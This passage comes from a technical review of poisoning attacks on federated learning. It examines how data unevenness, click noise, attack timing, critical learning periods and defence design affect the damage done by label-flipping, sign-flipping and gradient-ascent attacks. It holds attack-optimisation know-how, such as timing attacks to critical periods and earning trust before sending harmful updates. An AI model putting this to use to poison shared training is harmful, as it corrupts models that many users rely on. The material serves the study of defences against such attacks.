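| Groups of similar clients | High | 84% | 75% | 9 points |
| Random mix for each client | Low | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
| Random mix for each client | High | 86% | 59% | 27 points |

With random mixes, greater unevenness reduced clean accuracy by only two points but more than tripled the damage. A stronger attack reduced accuracy in the last row by 35 points, to 51%. Switching between two common ways of dividing the same images can therefore change the damage as much as switching datasets.

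Khan and colleagues attribute this to the wider spread of honest updates. They saw a similar pattern with FLDetector, a defence that looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time. With slight changes to the images or labels, it caught every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but none on the more uneven FEMNIST.

Uneven data strengthens some attacks and weakens others. In the FLPoison results under FedSGD, it raised the damage from sign-flipping by 6 points on MNIST but only about 1 point on CIFAR-10. It lowered the damage random noise did on MNIST from 38.9 points to 27.5. Uneven data seems to strengthen attacks designed to resemble honest updates the most.

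About half of the papers in the survey by Khan and colleagues used IID data. Because MNIST is also popular, many published defences have been tested under some of the mildest conditions.

### Text and search ranking

Most federated poisoning experiments use images. Khan and colleagues also attacked a language model trained on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with about 342,000 users as clients. The server selected 50 clients per round and took the plain mean of their updates. The attack did significant damage when 20% of clients were malicious, but none when fewer than 2% were.

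They contrast this with the finding by Shejwalkar and colleagues of damage at 0.01%, and they recommend datasets designed for federated learning. But the earlier study did not limit the length of malicious updates, so the comparison does not show that text models are more robust.

Search ranking offers a better-controlled test of noisy data. Wang and Zuccon (2023), in *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods*, used users' clicks to train models that rank search results, with ten clients and four public datasets. Malicious clients clicked on irrelevant documents and ignored relevant ones, much as a label-flipping client reverses its labels.

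The honest users were simulated, so the experimenters could change how noisy their clicks were without changing the documents or the model. On all four datasets, the attack did the most damage when honest clicks were noisiest. Two malicious clients out of ten significantly reduced ranking quality when honest clicks were noisy, but the system could withstand more attackers when honest users clicked perfectly. The pattern was similar for a linear model and a small neural network.

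A simple calculation shows why noise helps the attacker. Let g be the difference between an honest user's chance of clicking on a highly relevant document and on an irrelevant one. A malicious client reverses a perfect user's behaviour, so its difference is −1. If β is the share of malicious clients, the average difference is

(1 − β)g − β

which reaches zero at β = g/(1 + g).

| Honest users | Clicks on highly relevant documents | Clicks on irrelevant documents | Share left with 20% malicious | Malicious share that cancels the signal |
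|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Mostly accurate | 95% | 5% | 58% | 47% |
| Noisy | 90% | 40% | 40% | 33% |

The fourth column shows how much of the honest difference remains. Unlike the simulation, the calculation ignores the order of the results and the point at which users stop reading. It suggests that when the honest data carries a weaker signal, a smaller share of malicious clients is enough to cancel what honest clients teach the model.

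## Why the timing of an attack matters

Malicious clients may be active for only part of a training run, and when they are active can determine how much damage remains at the end. In 200-round runs, Tolpegin and colleagues let label-flipping clients take part either only before round 75 or only from round 75 onwards. The early attack left the final model almost unharmed, while the late one left it worse and unstable.

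Round 75 was chosen because accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST had begun to level off by then. In the early attack, recall for the relabelled class fell while the malicious clients were active, recovered quickly once they left, and ended at roughly the clean run's level, though a few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds to converge to it. In the late attack, recall swung sharply from round to round, and in one CIFAR-10 experiment it ended about ten points below the clean run.

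Besides starting later, the late attack lasts longer than the other and continues to the last round, so no honest training follows it. *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) helps to separate these factors by comparing label-flipping throughout training, in the middle and at the end, on eight types of model. The attack in the middle generally had little effect, while the other two did more damage. A logistic regression model attacked throughout and a convolutional network attacked at the end had the largest losses. Whether honest rounds follow the attack seems to matter most.

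### The number of malicious clients in each round

Tolpegin and colleagues also compared each round from 75 onwards with the one before it. Recall for the relabelled class could fall by 40 to 60 points when a round included three or four more malicious clients than the previous one, and could rise by as much when it included three or four fewer. Their final results therefore depended heavily on which clients took part in the last round.

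Such large jumps are rare if the server draws clients at random, because very few rounds then include three or more malicious clients. But an attacker may be able to make those rounds more common. Google's Gboard trains only on phones that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi, so many honest phones are unavailable during the day, while an attacker could keep its own phones plugged in.

Tolpegin and colleagues simulated the availability of malicious clients with a parameter α, the probability that each client the server selects is malicious while unselected malicious clients remain. They tested values from 0.6 to 0.9 in late attacks. When at least 10% of all clients were malicious, raising α increased the damage, and average recall losses exceeded 20 points in some settings. With fewer malicious clients, raising α made little difference.

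The expected number of malicious clients per round explains both results. The table assumes the server fills its five places one at a time.

| Malicious clients among 50 | Random selection | α = 0.6 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (4%) | 0.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 5 (10%) | 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

An attacker with two clients already gets both into almost every round at α = 0.6, so a higher α adds almost nothing. An attacker with five clients makes up 60% of the average round at α = 0.6 and 90% at α = 0.9. Although these five are only a tenth of all clients, they outnumber the honest ones in 68% of rounds at α = 0.6 and in 99% at α = 0.9. The experiment therefore measures the damage done by an attacker who dominates individual rounds, which is a far stronger attack than a 10% share suggests.

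### A simple model of recovery

Suppose an attack moves the global model away from the solution that honest training would reach, and each later honest round removes a tenth of the remaining error. After n honest rounds, the fraction of the damage left is

0.9ⁿ

Half the damage is gone seven rounds after the attack stops, and 90% is gone after 22. The early attack stops 125 rounds before training ends, so about two millionths of its damage remains at the end.

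The result is sensitive to how much each round repairs:

| Honest rounds after the attack | Each removes 10% | Each removes 5% | Each removes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% left | 60% left | 90% left |
| 25 | 7% left | 28% left | 78% left |
| 50 | 0.5% left | 8% left | 61% left |
| 125 | 0.0002% left | 0.2% left | 28% left |

In the same model, an attack that continues to the end does most of its damage in the last rounds. If every attacked round adds the same amount of error d, and the honest clients still remove a tenth of the total each round, the error levels off at 10d. The last 22 rounds account for 90% of that error. An attacker who starts at round 75 of 200 therefore does almost exactly the same damage as one who starts at round 1.

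The remaining error is small only if the original error was moderate. If the server takes a plain mean of the updates, a client that multiplies its update by 10²⁰ could cause an error so large that two millionths of it would still be enormous. If honest clients removed a tenth of the remaining error each round, they would need about 440 rounds to undo that factor, and a network with such extreme weights might no longer produce useful gradients.

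The model also assumes that honest training always leads back to the same solution at the same rate. This is reasonable for a problem with a single optimum, such as a regularised linear classifier. But the loss of a deep network has many local minima, and an early attack could push the network into a worse one that later training never leaves.

Many training schedules also shrink the step size over time, so honest rounds don't remove error at a constant rate. Suppose the first round can remove 10% of the error, and this fraction then falls by 3% of its value each round. By round 75, an honest round removes only about 1%, and the remaining 125 rounds leave 72% of the damage in place. An early attack could then do lasting harm even if the problem has only one optimum.

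### Evidence that early disturbances can last

Research on critical learning periods seems at first to contradict the early-attack result. The term comes from biology, where an early sensory deficit can cause permanent impairment even after it is corrected. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports a similar effect in non-federated training. The experimenters trained networks on blurred images, switched to sharp ones after a number of epochs (passes over the data), and measured the final accuracy. Networks were most sensitive to blur at around epoch 30, in the middle of the phase when they learned fastest. Blur introduced much later had little or no effect.

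When the experimenters instead turned images upside down or permuted the labels, the networks quickly regained normal accuracy once the data was corrected. The paper's explanation is that these changes affect only high-level features or the last layer, whereas blur removes fine detail from the input.

The test with permuted labels is especially relevant because the fixed reversal used in label-flipping is a permutation. The network's quick recovery in that test agrees with what Tolpegin and colleagues found. The test is weaker evidence about random label-flipping, which gives the network no consistent pattern to learn.

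Critical periods also vary between models. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found them in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically, and traced them to network depth and the structure of the data. Early deficits had a stronger effect in deeper networks, so a linear classifier and a deep network might recover differently from the same early attack.

Yan, Wang and Li looked for the same effect in federated training in *Seizing Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning* (2022). They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100 with 64 clients, 12 of them selected per round. Each client trained on between 10% and 70% of its data until a chosen "recover round", and on all of it afterwards. When the recover round was as late as round 20, final accuracy was considerably lower than with full data throughout, and further training did not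 close the gap. The effect was clearest when clients began with the smallest fraction of their data.

The default step size in these experiments shrank by 3% per round, the rate used in the calculation above, so slower repair could explain part of the loss, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Yan and colleagues still saw the effect with two constant step sizes. They also saw it with several batch sizes, and with both IID and uneven data.

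The effect of an attack's timing has been linked to Fisher information, which measures how much small changes in a model's parameters alter its predictions. Fisher information rose sharply while accuracy was climbing and fell once accuracy levelled off. This suggests that the early rounds shape the model most, but the match in timing does not establish the cause.

| Disturbance | What it affected | When it ended | Lasting effect |
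|---|---|---|---|
| One class relabelled | A minority of clients, 10% by default | Before round 75 of 200 | Almost none |
| Labels permuted or images turned upside down | All training data | At various epochs | Almost none |
| Images blurred | All training data | At various epochs | Lower accuracy if corrected too late |
| Less training data | Every client | At various rounds | Lower accuracy if corrected at round 20 or later |

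The findings are compatible because they describe different conditions. In the early label-flipping attack, most clients trained on correct data, and the malicious ones relabelled only one class. The model could therefore still learn edges, shapes and textures in the first 75 rounds, and afterwards it only had to relearn which label went with which picture. When images were blurred or data was withheld, no unaffected clients could make up for the loss.

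The critical-period experiments also measured the harm that remained after a deficit ended, so their finding that late blur does little harm does not contradict the damage done by an attack that starts late and continues to the last round.

### Does early model poisoning do lasting harm?

*DeFL* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a defence built on research into data deficits, assumes that severe poisoning early in training permanently lowers a model's final accuracy. Yan, Wang and colleagues cite that research, including their own, as support, but they did not test an attack that stops early. Their defence excludes every client it flags as suspicious during the critical period. Afterwards, it only reduces the weight of clients it has flagged often.

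DeFL treats a round as critical if a measure based on the size of the gradients has risen by more than a set threshold, 5% by default, since the round before. When Yan and colleagues raised the threshold to as much as 50%, the defence excluded suspected clients in fewer early rounds, but accuracy did not fall significantly. A larger drop might be expected if a few poisoned early rounds did severe permanent damage. However, Yan and colleagues attribute the small change to the reduced weights, which continued to limit the malicious clients' influence, so the experiment can't settle how much the early rounds matter.

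More direct evidence comes from Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning via Critical Learning Periods*. They compared attacks that use the same number of malicious clients in every round with attacks that use twice as many during the critical period and half as many afterwards. Concentrating the attack early increased the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 6.85, even though the attacker used fewer malicious clients on average. (The average is lower whenever the critical period covers less than a third of the rounds.)

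This is good evidence that early rounds can be valuable to an attacker. However, the attack never stopped, so the result does not show that early damage would last through a long period of honest training. Doubling the number of malicious clients may also overwhelm a robust aggregation rule that can handle the usual number. Doubling the number for an equally long period late in training would show how much of the effect comes from timing.

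*Maximizing Uncertainty for Federated learning via Bayesian Optimisation-based Model Poisoning* (2025) likewise reports that a different attack, which manipulates selected neurons, was more effective early in training than later. That comparison also concerns damage during the attack. The stronger early effect may also make the attack easier to detect.

None of this evidence shows what happens when sign-flipping or gradient ascent stops early. An experiment could run each attack for the first 75 rounds with a limit on update length, then continue with honest clients at a constant step size until accuracy stops improving. An accuracy gap that remained after that would be much stronger evidence of permanent harm.

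### How the three attacks change during training

The best time to attack also depends on the method. The table uses the one-parameter example from the section on gradient ascent, with a step size of 0.1. It shows how far one malicious client would push the model in a single round, given the error remaining at the start of that round. For label-flipping, the wrong labels pull the client towards an error of 2.

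| Error at the start of the round | Sign-flipping, λ = 1 | Gradient ascent, 10 steps | Gradient ascent, 50 steps | Label-flipping, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.59 | 116 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.016 | 1.16 | 1.30 |

Sign-flipping and gradient ascent both weaken as the error shrinks, although extra local steps can make up for this in gradient ascent. Only label-flipping gets stronger as the model approaches the correct solution, because its update grows with the model's distance from the wrong solution. Real classifiers behave similarly, since a wrong label produces a much larger gradient once the model is confident in the correct label.

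This helps explain the late-attack results of Tolpegin and colleagues. When a fifth of the clients flip labels in this example, the global model settles at an error of 0.4 wherever it starts, and covers 96% of the distance to that error in three rounds. A late attack can therefore do nearly all its damage within a few rounds, but the error shrinks equally fast if the malicious clients then leave. An unscaled sign-flipping attack by the same fifth of clients would do almost nothing to a model that had already converged.

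A defence can also be weaker at some stages of training than at others. Shaaban and colleagues started a tailored attack at rounds 1, 10, 20 and 30 on MNIST. One defence they tested, MUD-HoG, uses clients' past gradients to detect malicious ones, so malicious clients could evade it in the first rounds, when few past gradients were available. The attack took a few rounds to lower accuracy, so damage may become visible later than the round in which an attack begins.

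If a defence relies on clients' past behaviour, malicious clients can exploit it by behaving honestly for a while. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) studies attackers who decide independently in each round whether to send a harmful update or an honest one, partly to earn trust. The number of harmful updates then varies even if the server selects the same clients every time. A rule that discards a fixed number of updates will let harmful ones through in some rounds and discard honest ones in others. The honest rounds also weaken the attack, because they help to repair the model.

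### Why slow training can help the attacker

Khan and colleagues argue that slow convergence gives an attacker more time. This applies to many published tests, since about 40% of the defence papers they surveyed used FedSGD, which converges slowly. In an earlier MNIST experiment they cite, a tailored attack on the trimmed mean reduced accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds of FedSGD. In their own 50-round run with FedAvg, the same type of attack lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points.

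A run of 2,000 rounds gives a persistent attacker 40 times as many chances to interfere as a run of 50, but it also gives honest clients proportionally more chances to repair the damage. The number of rounds alone therefore can't explain the difference.

Another possible reason comes from the recovery model. Suppose again that the attacker adds an error of d in every round. If honest clients remove 10% of the accumulated error per round, it reaches 9.9d after 50 rounds and can never exceed 10d. If they remove only 1%, it reaches 39d after 50 rounds and 100d after 2,000. The final error is about ten times as large in the second case. Slower repair accounts for a factor of about 4 in the first 50 rounds, and the extra rounds account for a further factor of 2.5.

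This calculation assumes that the attacker's updates are equally large in both runs. That isn't true of an unscaled sign-flipping client, because its updates shrink along with the honest ones. In the simplest case, the attack removes the same fraction of every honest step whether training is fast or slow. A tailored attack or a fixed limit on update length may let the attacker keep sending larger updates than the honest clients do.

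FedAvg's extra local steps can make gradient ascent attacks stronger. The comparison by Khan and colleagues tested neither gradient ascent nor sign-flipping, so it does not show that FedAvg is safer against every attack.

### When harmful updates cancel each other

An attack can also lose its effect while it is still running. In their work on fake clients, Xie and colleagues noticed that harmful updates often push a parameter up in one round and down in the next. They measured a "flipping rate", the fraction of a malicious update's parameters whose direction has reversed since the previous round.

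Their test used MNIST and the trimmed mean, with one fake client for every five genuine ones. One of the attacks tries to push the global model opposite to the direction in which honest training would move it. Xie and colleagues gave it access to every participating client's model, and found two distinct phases:

| Part of training | Flipping rate | Global model |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly the first 1,000 rounds | About 10% | High test error |
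| Roughly the last 1,500 rounds | More than 40% | Test error falls and the model becomes accurate |

The attack continued in every round, but its damage faded. Another attack, which pulls the global model towards a fixed random model, had a flipping rate above 35% throughout.

A random-walk calculation shows how much difference the flipping rate can make. Suppose an attacker moves one parameter by one unit in each of 1,000 rounds, and each move reverses the previous direction with probability f. Ignoring any repair by honest clients, the typical (root-mean-square) distance from the starting point is about

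√(1,000 · (1 − f)/f)

A parameter's net movement is 95 units at a flipping rate of 10% and 39 units at 40%, compared with 1,000 units if it always moved in the same direction.

The flipping rate probably rises because the honest clients' average update becomes noisier as training converges. Early in training, this average points fairly steadily towards a better model, so an attack that opposes it is steady too. Near convergence, the average is close to zero and its direction depends mostly on which examples and clients happened to be selected. An attacker who reverses that direction is then reversing noise, and chance alone would produce a flipping rate approaching 50%.

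Sign-flipping should have the same problem, since the updates it reverses become smaller and less consistent. Label-flipping with a fixed rule should be affected less, because the wrong labels stay the same and train the model towards the same mistakes in every round. The test by Xie and colleagues did not include either attack, and other changes late in training may also have contributed to the fall in error. The test shows that a high error rate in the first thousand rounds does not reliably predict the damage that will remain after several thousand more.
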